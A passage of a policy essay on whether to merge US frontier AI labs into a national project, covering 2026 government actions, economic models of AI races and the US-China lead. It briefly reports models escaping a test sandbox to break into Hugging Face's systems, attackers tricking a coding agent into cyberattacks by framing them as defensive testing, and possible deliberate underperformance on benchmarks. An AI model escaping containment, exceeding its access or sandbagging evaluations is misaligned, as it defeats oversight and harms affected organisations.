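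On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse thought in late November that the court probably would, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Under the latest rulings, the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its own systems but may not stop its contractors from dealing with the company elsewhere.

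The Pentagon could expel Anthropic partly because it had other suppliers. Rozenshtein reports that other leading labs had already agreed to its terms for unclassified work, and xAI for classified work as well. Competition between labs gave the government a way to get its terms without owning a lab. The expulsion also moved the industry further from a merger, because Anthropic kept its staff, weights and private customers, and went on training frontier models outside the military's reach. A President who thought those models were as dangerous as nuclear weapons would probably not have been satisfied with that outcome.

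### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the Commerce Department issued a directive in June requiring Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

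The reported reason for the withdrawal was the models' skill at hacking. Anthropic had said that a preview of its most advanced model had, on its own, found critical weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. The withdrawal did not last, and by December the public could use a later version, Fable 5.2.

Officials had removed a leading lab's best products from the world market, at least for a time, without owning any of the company. This is strong evidence that the state can control who uses a model while leaving the company private. It is weaker evidence that the state can control development, because the directive restricted who could receive the models and did not stop Anthropic from training a successor or other labs from catching up.

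### Equity stakes, the accord and the task force

Trump suggested in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. That would bring it closer to owning them, but control would be very expensive. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was aiming for a stock market value above $2 trillion and that OpenAI was seeking private funding at a value of about $1.4 trillion. At those prices, 51 percent of both companies would cost more than $1.7 trillion. Congress would have to provide that money unless the owners donated their shares or the government forced down the price.

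Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the fullest account of the text, which takes up one page, with the signatures on another.

The text calls for four layers of control. Each company that trains or deploys frontier models should monitor their abilities and behaviour, watch for dangers such as help with biological or chemical weapons, and make sure its models do not break into other people's systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the faults it finds. An independent outside auditor should also assess the controls. A committee of independent directors should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company acts on them.

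The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. For now they have no new legal duties. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord sets no limit on the speed of development, which matters for whether it could slow a race. It also gives the government no say in whether the companies train a model, and doesn't ask them to share research or compute.

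On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Congress has given it no powers of its own. Its officials can call meetings and set deadlines, as they did for the labs' outside auditors. A lab that missed such a deadline would not be breaking the law, but an official from another department might then use that department's powers against the lab.

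Even taken together, these steps do not merge the labs or create a single project. The United States still has several private companies racing to build the most capable models, though the government now intervenes more often in how the companies sell them.

### Who wants public ownership?

Spencer Ackerman, who called for nationalization in October 2026, objects to oligarchs owning the technology. The state could end that ownership without merging the labs. If it owned three separate labs, they might still race each other for budgets and prestige.

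Adam Thierer, who argued in June against government control, points to earlier technological revolutions in which people demanded central management. That history is a good reason to be suspicious of the demand, but it does not show that it is always wrong. For example, the United States has kept its nuclear weapons under government control since 1945, and almost nobody wants them to be privately owned.

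The administration's public statements are much closer to Thierer. At the signing of the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed the same document and called it only "a start". But the same administration gave Anthropic an ultimatum and cut off its foreign customers. It is clearly willing to command a single company when it thinks national security is at stake, even though it dislikes general rules for the industry.

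Other writers want more public authority without public ownership. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should write the rules for military AI. He argues that if Congress had already passed limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the Pentagon and the threat would never have arisen.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* proposes another way to get control, through open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A government that runs such a model on its own computers does not need a supplier's permission, and the supplier cannot take the model away. But a government that relied on open weights would have to do without the labs' best models, which are more capable. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American government tests in July 2026 of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Given 41 software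 weaknesses to exploit, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged twenty.

### Would scale leave only one lab?

The United States nearly has a national project by Aschenbrenner's loosest standard, which requires only a few labs with large defence contracts. The more interesting claim is that the labs will end up as one organisation under the state. People who believe this usually cite economies of scale, the advantage of automating research first, or national security.

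The argument from scale starts with the cost of training. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* gives estimates for four of OpenAI's models:

| Model | Year | Estimated training cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | $43,000 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $4–5 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $60–100 million |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | about $500 million |

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that costs at the leading edge multiply by between two and three and a half each year. After five more years, a cost of $500 million would become $16 billion at the lower rate and about $260 billion at the higher one. Many big technology companies could pay $16 billion, but $260 billion might be too much for anyone but a government or a merged industry.

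Training also costs the same whether ten people use the model or a billion do. If two labs each spend $16 billion on models with nearly the same abilities, merging them could save most of what one lab spends. Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when one producer can supply everyone more cheaply than two or more could.

But wasteful competition can survive for a long time if the market is big enough. Suppose customers pay the industry $400 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and staying at the frontier costs each lab $100 billion a year. Four labs can then cover their costs. There would be room for only one if the cost per lab rose above $200 billion. If AI becomes as useful as its developers expect, the $400 billion will grow too. Large airliners and advanced chips are also very expensive to develop, and each industry has a handful of producers rather than one.

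Costs may not keep rising so steeply either. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* reports that OpenAI used less compute for the main stage of training GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and got a better model through more work on later stages. Scale explains well why there are so few frontier labs, but it gives little reason to expect exactly one. If only one lab did survive, it would be a private monopoly, and the government would still have to decide whether to take it over, regulate it or help a competitor.

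### Would the first lab to automate research run away with the lead?

The second argument is that one lab's small lead could grow until its rival drops out, even if costs do not rise. Suppose lab A is three months ahead of lab B when its AI becomes good enough to do AI research, and A's progress then speeds up tenfold. In the three months before B's AI reaches the same level, A makes as much progress as it would previously have made in two and a half years. A could use its better models to win customers, buy up compute and pull further ahead, until B gave up or sold itself to A.

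This could happen, and it is harder to rule out than a natural monopoly. It requires A's progress to stay fast after the easy improvements run out, and B to learn little from A. But B's research will speed up three months after A's, and B can hire people from A, study A's products and guess which methods worked. A might also run short of chips, which AI researchers cannot produce quickly. If these effects are strong, A's lead in months stays about the same, even though each month brings much more progress.

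Even a real runaway would not automatically produce a national project. It would leave A's executives in charge of the only leading system, which is the outcome Aschenbrenner fears. The state would have to notice and act before A became too powerful to control, and government may be slowest to understand the technology at that moment. But officials could get involved without passing a nationalization law. They could propose to work with A, with the export and procurement powers they used in 2026 as an unspoken threat.

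### Must a military technology belong to the state?

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that states have always ended up governing technologies that affect their power, and that AI will be no exception. Events in 2026 support this, but a state can govern a technology without owning the companies that make it. Armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives, computers and jet engines, and in the United States private companies make most of these. The government can protect the design of a bomber without hiding how a power station works, so it keeps the last few steps of making a weapon secret and buys the rest on the open market. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state controls so much of the process from raw material to finished weapon.

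A general-purpose model might be of little military use until soldiers and engineers had combined it with secret data, special software and weapons. AI would then be more like electricity, and the state could guard those additions and leave the labs alone. But if anyone with the weights could simply tell the model to attack something, AI would be more like nuclear weapons. The weights and the huge clusters of chips needed to produce them would then be the dangerous part, much as enriched uranium is the hard part of making a nuclear weapon.

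The comparison with electricity was fairly strong in 2024, when Aschenbrenner wrote, because models needed a lot of help to finish any long task. It has since weakened. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a group the company linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and the attackers needed only fairly simple, mostly free software to direct it.

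Even these attacks fall short of the atomic bomb. The attackers succeeded only a few times, and they had to check results that the model had exaggerated or made up. They also had to trick the model into treating the work as defensive security testing, and the agent they used was a commercial product for writing software. A model can be both a serious weapon and an everyday office tool, which makes it difficult for a state to restrict access to it. When the US government became alarmed about the hacking abilities of Fable and Mythos, it used export controls and left Anthropic in private hands.

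The year also partly tested Aschenbrenner's claim that an alarming event would push the government into a project. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a supposedly isolated test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta reported incidents of their own. Basu calls this the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. The government had several legal powers it could have used, but it responded with a voluntary accord, leaving the labs separate and letting them audit themselves. The incidents killed nobody, and a worse shock might still produce the sudden change that Aschenbrenner expects.

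## Would merging the labs end the race between American companies?

In the best-known economic models of AI races, a developer with no rivals is more careful than developers who compete, which is an argument for merging all the labs into one. The results differ for mergers that leave more than one lab. Cutting four labs to two makes the race much safer in one model and more reckless in another.

### The first model of the race

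Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, representing its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance of avoiding a disaster, so a level of 0.4 means a 60 percent chance of disaster.

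How much a team minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, matters too. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it does not care who wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) sets out the equations for the payoffs. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus the enmity. If there is a disaster, everybody gets 0.

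Suppose lab A's capability is 0.2 higher than lab B's, both labs know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.4, B can win only with a safety level below 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.2. B would get half of 0.4, or 0.2, by losing, so it has no reason to cut corners. If A chose 0.6 instead, B could win with a safety level just under 0.4. That would give B an expected payoff of just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 for losing, so B would overtake A. A therefore chooses 0.4. In general, the winner's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

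More teams make this worse because they narrow the gap between the best team and the second best. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk of disaster is 67 percent with two teams, 75 percent with three and 80 percent with four. If capabilities run from 0 to 4, skill affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does, and the figures fall to 23, 32 and 39 percent.

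More teams can lower the risk instead of raising it when each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability c then chooses a safety of c/(1 + (n − 1)e), up to 1, where n is the number of teams and e is enmity. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent. With capabilities from 0 to 5, the same change lowers it from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because the best of five teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, and a very capable team can be safe and still be likely to win. *Racing to the Precipice* therefore claims only that extra teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

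If a team loses nothing by working on safety except its place in the race, then a team with no rivals has no reason to give up any safety, and its risk of disaster is zero. But a real lab with no competitor would still have to pay for safety research, and might not know how to make its system safe however much it spent.

### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety delays its AGI but makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe.

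They find that splitting an industry into more firms moves resources from safety to speed, even if the industry's total resources stay the same. Suppose the industry has 120,000 chips. A single firm might use 60,000 for safety and 60,000 for speed. If the chips were split evenly among four firms, each would have three rivals to worry about and might put 24,000 of its 30,000 chips into speed. The industry would then use 96,000 chips for speed and 24,000 for safety, so AGI would come sooner and be more likely to cause a catastrophe.

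In the model, a firm can expect to benefit from reaching AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, the danger is so great that even the firms should expect AGI to leave them worse off, yet they keep racing. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

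For example, suppose a firm values winning safely at 100 and a catastrophe at -1,000, and AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Even a firm sure to win should expect to lose 120, because its expected gain is 80 and its expected loss is 200. But if it drops out and a rival builds AGI anyway, it should expect to lose 200. So it stays in, although it would be better off if everyone stopped. This could explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on it.

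In the model, giving each firm more money or chips always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. Below the critical size, the extra resources can lower the risk because firms can put more into both speed and safety, while above it they raise the risk. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The USCC's 2024 proposal included the support but not the limit. Whether that would be dangerous depends on whether the real industry is above or below the critical size, and nobody can determine that from a theoretical model.

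Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list consolidation among the policies that can help "in some environments". Another is cautious public entry, in which the government starts a project that puts safety before speed, and its private competitors respond by becoming more careful. This would add a lab rather than merge the existing ones. It also requires the government's project to be cautious, and Aschenbrenner's would not be, since its leader's first task would be to build AGI fast.

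### Why two labs could be worse than four

Polborn reached a different result a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that paper's model, developers decide how tightly to restrict what their technology can do. Looser restrictions make it stronger against competitors, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everybody.

The risk depends only on the least careful developer. Any developer more careful than that one gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all developers are equally reckless. How reckless they are depends on the one who most wants to win.

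Suppose the developers are evenly matched and each one's chance of winning is proportional to the strength of its technology. If one developer makes its technology 1 percent stronger, its chance of winning rises by 0.25 percentage points when it has one rival, 0.22 when it has two and 0.19 when it has three. With more rivals, someone else will probably win anyway, so a developer gains less by taking a risk, while a catastrophe would be just as bad. Two is therefore the most dangerous number of developers if the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. By Polborn's formula, three are more dangerous than two if the developer keenest to win values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe.

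A single developer is safer than any of these. On this model, merging four American labs into one would reduce the danger, but merging them into two could increase it.

The two models differ partly because restraint has no direct cost in Polborn's, while firms in the 2026 model draw on the same budget for safety and speed. Real labs have too few chips for everything they want to do, as in the 2026 model, and several of them sell competing products at once, as in Polborn's. It is therefore hard to know whether a merger that leaves two labs would help, and supporters of merging should not assume that every step towards one lab is an improvement.

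### What would persuade a lab to wait a month?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the pressure each lab faces. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs choose how much of their compute to use for making AI more capable. Going more slowly gives them more time to learn about safety before each new level of capability.

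Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk in each month. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year comes to 0.12, or about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. A lab will accept one more month of delay only if the same delay by every lab would cut the industry's cumulative hazard by at least:

**Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)**

- **N** is the number of labs.
- **r** is the discount rate, which measures how much a lab dislikes waiting for its money. Gan uses 0.25 percent a month.
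- **κ** (kappa) measures how much an early arrival helps a lab win the market. At Gan's value of 0.075 a month, being a year ahead of a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by about 2.5.
- **Π** (capital pi) is the value of the commercial prize that goes to one winner.
- **B** is what each lab is worth without the prize, if there is no catastrophe. Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times as much, so Π = 3B.

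In a race between three labs, a month's delay lowers a lab's expected value by 0.25 percent because it has to wait and by about 2.5 percent because a rival becomes more likely to win the prize, for a total of 2.75 percent. A lab that waits alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove by waiting together. Waiting alone is therefore worthwhile only if the reduction from all three waiting would be at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

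| Labs | Waiting, Nr | Competing for the prize | Hazard cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00% | 9.64% | 10.6% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.50% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 0.50% | 4.50% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 0 | 0.25% |

With one lab, N − 1 is zero, so only r is left in the formula. No rival can take the prize from the lab, and it gets the full benefit of its own caution. It will wait a month for a safety gain about one thirty-third as large as each of three racing labs would require.

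Gan then calculates how fast labs would go and how often a catastrophe would follow:

| Scenario | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Labs coordinate fully | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Labs coordinate, but can delay by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

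The figures of 75 percent and 18 months for three labs are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would put half of their compute into capability research, and chose κ to produce that result. The model calculates the other rows from these numbers, so none of the figures are forecasts. If the starting figure is 25 percent instead of 75, coordination lowers it to about 4 percent, and each of three labs would wait a month for a hazard cut of only 1.7 percent.

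The row for full coordination also shows roughly what a single lab would do, because the threshold is 0.25 percent in both cases. When one rule slows every lab equally, no lab gets ahead or falls behind by obeying it. In this model, therefore, a merger and a binding common rule remove the same pressure, and the choice between them depends on which the government could carry out.

One careful lab among several achieves much less than coordination among all of them. If one of three labs cuts its capability research to the fully coordinated level, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement from full coordination. This is reason to doubt that a cautious public project could do much while private labs kept racing beside it.

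Gan's result about the number of labs depends on how the model counts danger. In the main version, the industry's total hazard at a given pace is the same however many labs there are, so each of four labs contributes a quarter of it. In another version, each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, as each extra nuclear reactor adds its own risk of an accident. The hazard cut that a lab requires is then about 7.5 percent with two labs, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. More labs therefore don't always mean more pressure to race, and merging four into three would slightly increase the pressure on each. The total danger still rises with every added lab in the cases Gan calculated, from one to five, because there are more labs that could cause the catastrophe.

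### Would the merged lab use its freedom to wait?

Gan changes the number of labs without moving any compute between them, whereas a real merger would pool their chips. In Gan's equations, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress at a given level of capability. If a project combined three equal labs and still used half of its compute for capability research, it would finish the takeoff period in about 12.5 months instead of 18. The merged lab's managers would have to slow down deliberately to make it safer than the labs it replaced.

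Merged labs might not slow down enough. The coordinated pace in Gan's model is the one that is best for the labs, and it leaves out losses to everyone else. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a monopolist releases an AI system at the right time for society only if two ratios are equal: the harm to outsiders divided by the harm the company must pay for, and the benefit to customers divided by the company's profit.

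Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of damage and the company would have to pay $10 billion of it. Outsiders would bear nine times as much harm as the company. If customers gain only twice as much from the product as the company earns, the company will be too willing to release it early, even though it has no competitor. Higher liability would help with a private monopoly. A government project might not respond to liability at all, since taxpayers would pay its damages, so it would have to be restrained by its orders and by the people who could enforce them.

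### Can competitors stop without merging?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to the others. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that this kind of model cannot show whether labs would stop if they could watch each other. It instead models labs that advance over time and share a risk of disaster. If that risk is high compared with profits, each lab would want to stop as long as its rivals stop too.

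Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result for two firms that continually choose how fast to develop their technology, from a complete pause to a full race. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. If the danger grows slowly as the technology's lead over safety research widens, both firms may race forever. If it grows quickly, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Two evenly matched firms may then pause together while the gap is small to let safety research catch up, but they race if the gap is beyond a certain size.

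A merger matters most when labs think the risk is low or cannot see what the others are doing. In *Racing to Ruin*, poor monitoring leads to a war of attrition, in which each lab keeps going in the hope that another will give up first. Gan notes that hidden capabilities also make a joint pause harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A merger would largely solve the monitoring problem because managers would no longer have to guess what rival labs were training, though inspectors might solve it too.

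Competition can even make firms wait too long to release an AI system. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms can each release a system immediately or test it privately first. Releasing early brings a larger market share, but it also shows everyone whether the technology is safe. If private tests are poor and both firms use similar technology, each may wait for the other to release first and learn from the result.

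In their model, for a given first-mover advantage, firms race to the bottom when the technology is fairly unlikely to be unsafe. As that risk rises, firms begin to hold back and let others experiment, and if it is higher still, no firm releases early, with or without competition. This result depends on firms being able to withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but developers could not simply withdraw a system that had escaped their control.

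### Experiments with people and language models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simple race in pairs. In each round, players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average.

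The player in front won a prize, and tied players shared it. The winner then risked losing everything. This risk depended on how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, and could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent in different groups.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the game for language models, with a prize of 100 points. From its payoffs, we can work out why racing is tempting. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe in the 90 percent group, they can expect fewer than 7. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against someone who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize, with only a 10 percent chance of losing it, and can expect about 99 points.

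Players often chose Unsafe, even in the 90 percent group. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether players chose it less often at 90 percent than at 60, and found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

The clearest of the other patterns was that players responded to their opponents. In the fullest statistical model, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

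The experiment supports part of the case for a merger, because it suggests that a rival's behaviour can push people to take risks they might otherwise avoid. It cannot show how much a merger would help, because every race had two players and there were no larger groups or lone players for comparison. The risk also fell only on the winner who had taken it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

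Pham and colleagues had seven language models play races with two to five participants. In the larger races, Unsafe choices did not steadily increase or decrease as the group grew, and the pattern differed from model to model.

This is weak evidence about real labs, and Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory. Some models could repeat the rules correctly but failed to keep track of the race or miscalculated their expected payoffs. Changing the labels on the choices could also change which ones the models picked. The rewards also varied with group size. When everybody chose Safe, each player gained about 0.33 points a round in a group of three but lost 0.2 points a round in a group of five.

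### Rivalry inside the project

Forethought points out that teams within a single project may still race each other for chips, promotion or credit for a discovery, much as Los Alamos and Livermore competed. If the project gave the best jobs and the most compute to whichever team finished first, teams would have a smaller version of the incentive to race that companies have now.

The director of a national project could stop a race between its teams more easily than anyone can stop a race between companies. The director could order every team to pause and could reward people who find faults, and a team that disobeyed could not take its model to market. But a director under pressure to show results might prefer to let the teams compete. Models of the AI race leave out this problem because they treat each lab as a single decision-maker.

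### What if competition rewards safety?

The models mostly treat safety as something that slows a lab down and never attracts customers, so they cannot be used to test Forethought's argument that companies may compete to be safer, a "race to the top". If they do compete this way, a merger would remove some of the pressure to be careful along with the pressure to rush.

Gan's formula gives a rough idea of how strong this effect would have to be. Suppose customers trust a lab more when it waits, and this offsets half of the harm that waiting does to its chance of winning the prize. With three labs, the part of the threshold that comes from the prize falls from 7.5 to 3.75 percent, and the total falls to 4.5 percent. That is slightly better than removing one of the three labs, but still eighteen times the threshold for a single lab. A race to the top could therefore be a good substitute for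 a partial merger, but it would be much less effective than a complete one.

Customers who cannot see the most dangerous faults are unlikely to reward caution this much, and a lab that releases a better model first can win them over at once. Forethought puts more weight on regulation, and concludes that a single project would reduce racing between Western labs, but perhaps not by much more than good regulation would.

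### Foreign competitors

Gan leaves foreign labs out of the model. This makes a merger look better than it would be in practice, because an American project with a Chinese competitor close behind would still be in a race. If the competitor were an equal and wanted the same prize, the formula would have to count two labs, and the American project would wait a month only if doing so cut the hazard by at least 5 percent, rather than 0.25 percent.

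If the Chinese lab were a year behind, the closest case in Gan's calculations would be coordination with a delay of at most 12 months. The chance of catastrophe in that case is 47 percent, compared with 53 percent for two racing American labs with no foreign competitor. Most of the fall to 6 percent comes from waiting more than four years, which a merged lab could do only if nobody abroad could overtake it in the meantime.

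## Would it calm or intensify the race with China?

Supporters of a merger think it would lengthen the American lead over China enough to allow a long pause. Critics think it would push China to speed up, and some fear it could start a war.

### How going faster could make room to slow down

Suppose the best American lab is 24 months away from AGI and the best Chinese lab is 31 months away, so the American lead is seven months. Now suppose the American labs merge, pool their chips and researchers, and reach AGI in 18 months. If nothing changes in China, the lead grows to 13 months. The project could stop for a year to study its new system and still be ahead when it started again.

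Forethought accepts this reasoning, and calls it somewhat paradoxical that speeding up American development could reduce racing. But the pause would not delay superintelligence any further, because China would still reach human-level AI in month 31 and could continue from there. The merger would give safety researchers six more months to experiment on a human-level system instead of a weaker one. That would help a great deal if they have to test their methods on the dangerous system itself, but much less if they can develop them on today's models.

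### How far behind is China?

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI capability. Only American models have topped that index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In late November, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the gap might be up to nine months, and attributed it partly to export controls.

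Other reports suggest the US lead is very small. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the lead at around 3 percent in October.

Both kinds of estimate could be right, because a small difference in scores can take months to close. If the best models improve by half a percent a month on some test, a 3 percent gap amounts to six months. The people deciding on a pause would need to know the lead in months, but Barnett and Scher warn that developers could deliberately make their models do badly on tests. An official who thought the lead might be anywhere from four to 14 months could safely plan on only four.

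The gap might also change once the Americans stopped, because some of China's progress comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). In the post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important figure is what the gap would be if American labs slowed down. Suppose half of a Chinese lab's progress depends on new American models. If those stopped coming, the lab might work at half speed and need 14 months to close a seven-month gap. A pause could then last longer than today's lead suggests, although the Chinese lab could keep learning from older American models for a while.

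### China's shortage of chips

The United States leads China by much more in computing power than in the quality of its models. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it to use in 2026 as Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. That ratio should fall to 11 by 2028. But Nvidia also gets more computing power from each gigabyte of memory, and this advantage should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Multiplying the two ratios suggests that Nvidia's total advantage in computing power will fall only from about 200-fold to about 100-fold.

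These figures leave out the chips China buys abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Washington has already allowed some H200 sales under conditions. Export decisions like this could change the lead as much as a merger would, and the government can make them without a merger.

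### How much would pooling add?

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that a US national project could, by the end of 2027, train a model with about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, a scale that Belfield described for 2030. They assume that the United States would put nearly all of its AI chips into the project and spend as large a share of its GDP as it did on the Apollo moon programme at its peak, which would be about $244 billion a year.

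The project would have computing power equal to about 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit for comparing AI hardware. Running all of it in one place would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could supply the power by using gas plants already planned for 2027 and giving the project priority under the Defense Production Act.

Berg and Ho expect the national project as a whole to bring the growth of training runs forward by about two years. Merging the industry's computing resources, with little other help, would account for about one of those years, because it would give the largest project four to five times as much compute as it would otherwise have, and training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. The project would not need many extra chips, since Berg and Ho find that $244 billion a year is in line with what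 American companies were already on course to spend.

Gaining a year's growth in compute by pooling chips would probably add less than a year to the American lead. Researchers have to run smaller experiments before they risk a giant training run, and each experiment depends on the results of the last. Berg and Ho suggest this may be partly why GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. Progress also depends on better algorithms, which pooling chips does not automatically produce.

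### What China might do in response

Forethought's first worry is that China would merge its own labs. This could cancel the American gain, or even exceed it if China's chips are spread more thinly across labs than America's. If the best-equipped Chinese lab has a tenth of the country's AI compute, pooling would give it ten times as much. That equals about 20 months of growth at fourfold a year, compared with about 12 to 14 months for the American project. Beijing may also be able to force a merger faster than Washington can.

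But China might centralise anyway. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario by the AI Futures Project, predicts that China will keep about 12 percent of the world's AI compute and combine it in a single national effort, while the two or three largest American companies will have between 15 and 20 percent each by the end of 2027. China's project would then have nearly as much compute as any one of those companies, but three of them together would have about four or five times as much as China. On this forecast, a merger would keep the United States from wasting its advantage.

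The merged project might also be slow. Four companies would have to agree on software, salaries and who was in charge, and government rules on security and purchasing would take up researchers' time. Forethought adds that fewer projects may mean fewer new ideas. Separate labs trying different training methods would quickly discover which one works, while a merged project might lose months if its director preferred the wrong one.

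China could also try to slow the project. It would have more reason to steal from it, though *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report calling for better protection of AI research, says that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab already. Forethought also mentions a blockade of Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A blockade would hurt China too, but it could deprive the American project of the chips its lead depends on.

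The table shows how some of these responses could change the example. The last column assumes that lab B is three months behind lab A and that no rule makes them pause together.

| | American system | Chinese system | National lead | Longest pause before a rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labs stay separate** | Month 24 | Month 31 | 7 months | 3 months |
| **They merge and China does nothing** | Month 18 | Month 31 | 13 months | 13 months |
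| **China pools its labs too** | Month 18 | Month 27 | 9 months | 9 months |
| **Bureaucracy also delays the merged project** | Month 22 | Month 27 | 5 months | 5 months |

In the bottom row, the merger shortens the national lead from seven months to five, but the project can still pause for longer than A could alone. If a common rule had made A and B pause together instead, they could have used all seven months, and China would have had less reason to hurry.

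### Would a project built to beat China ever stop?

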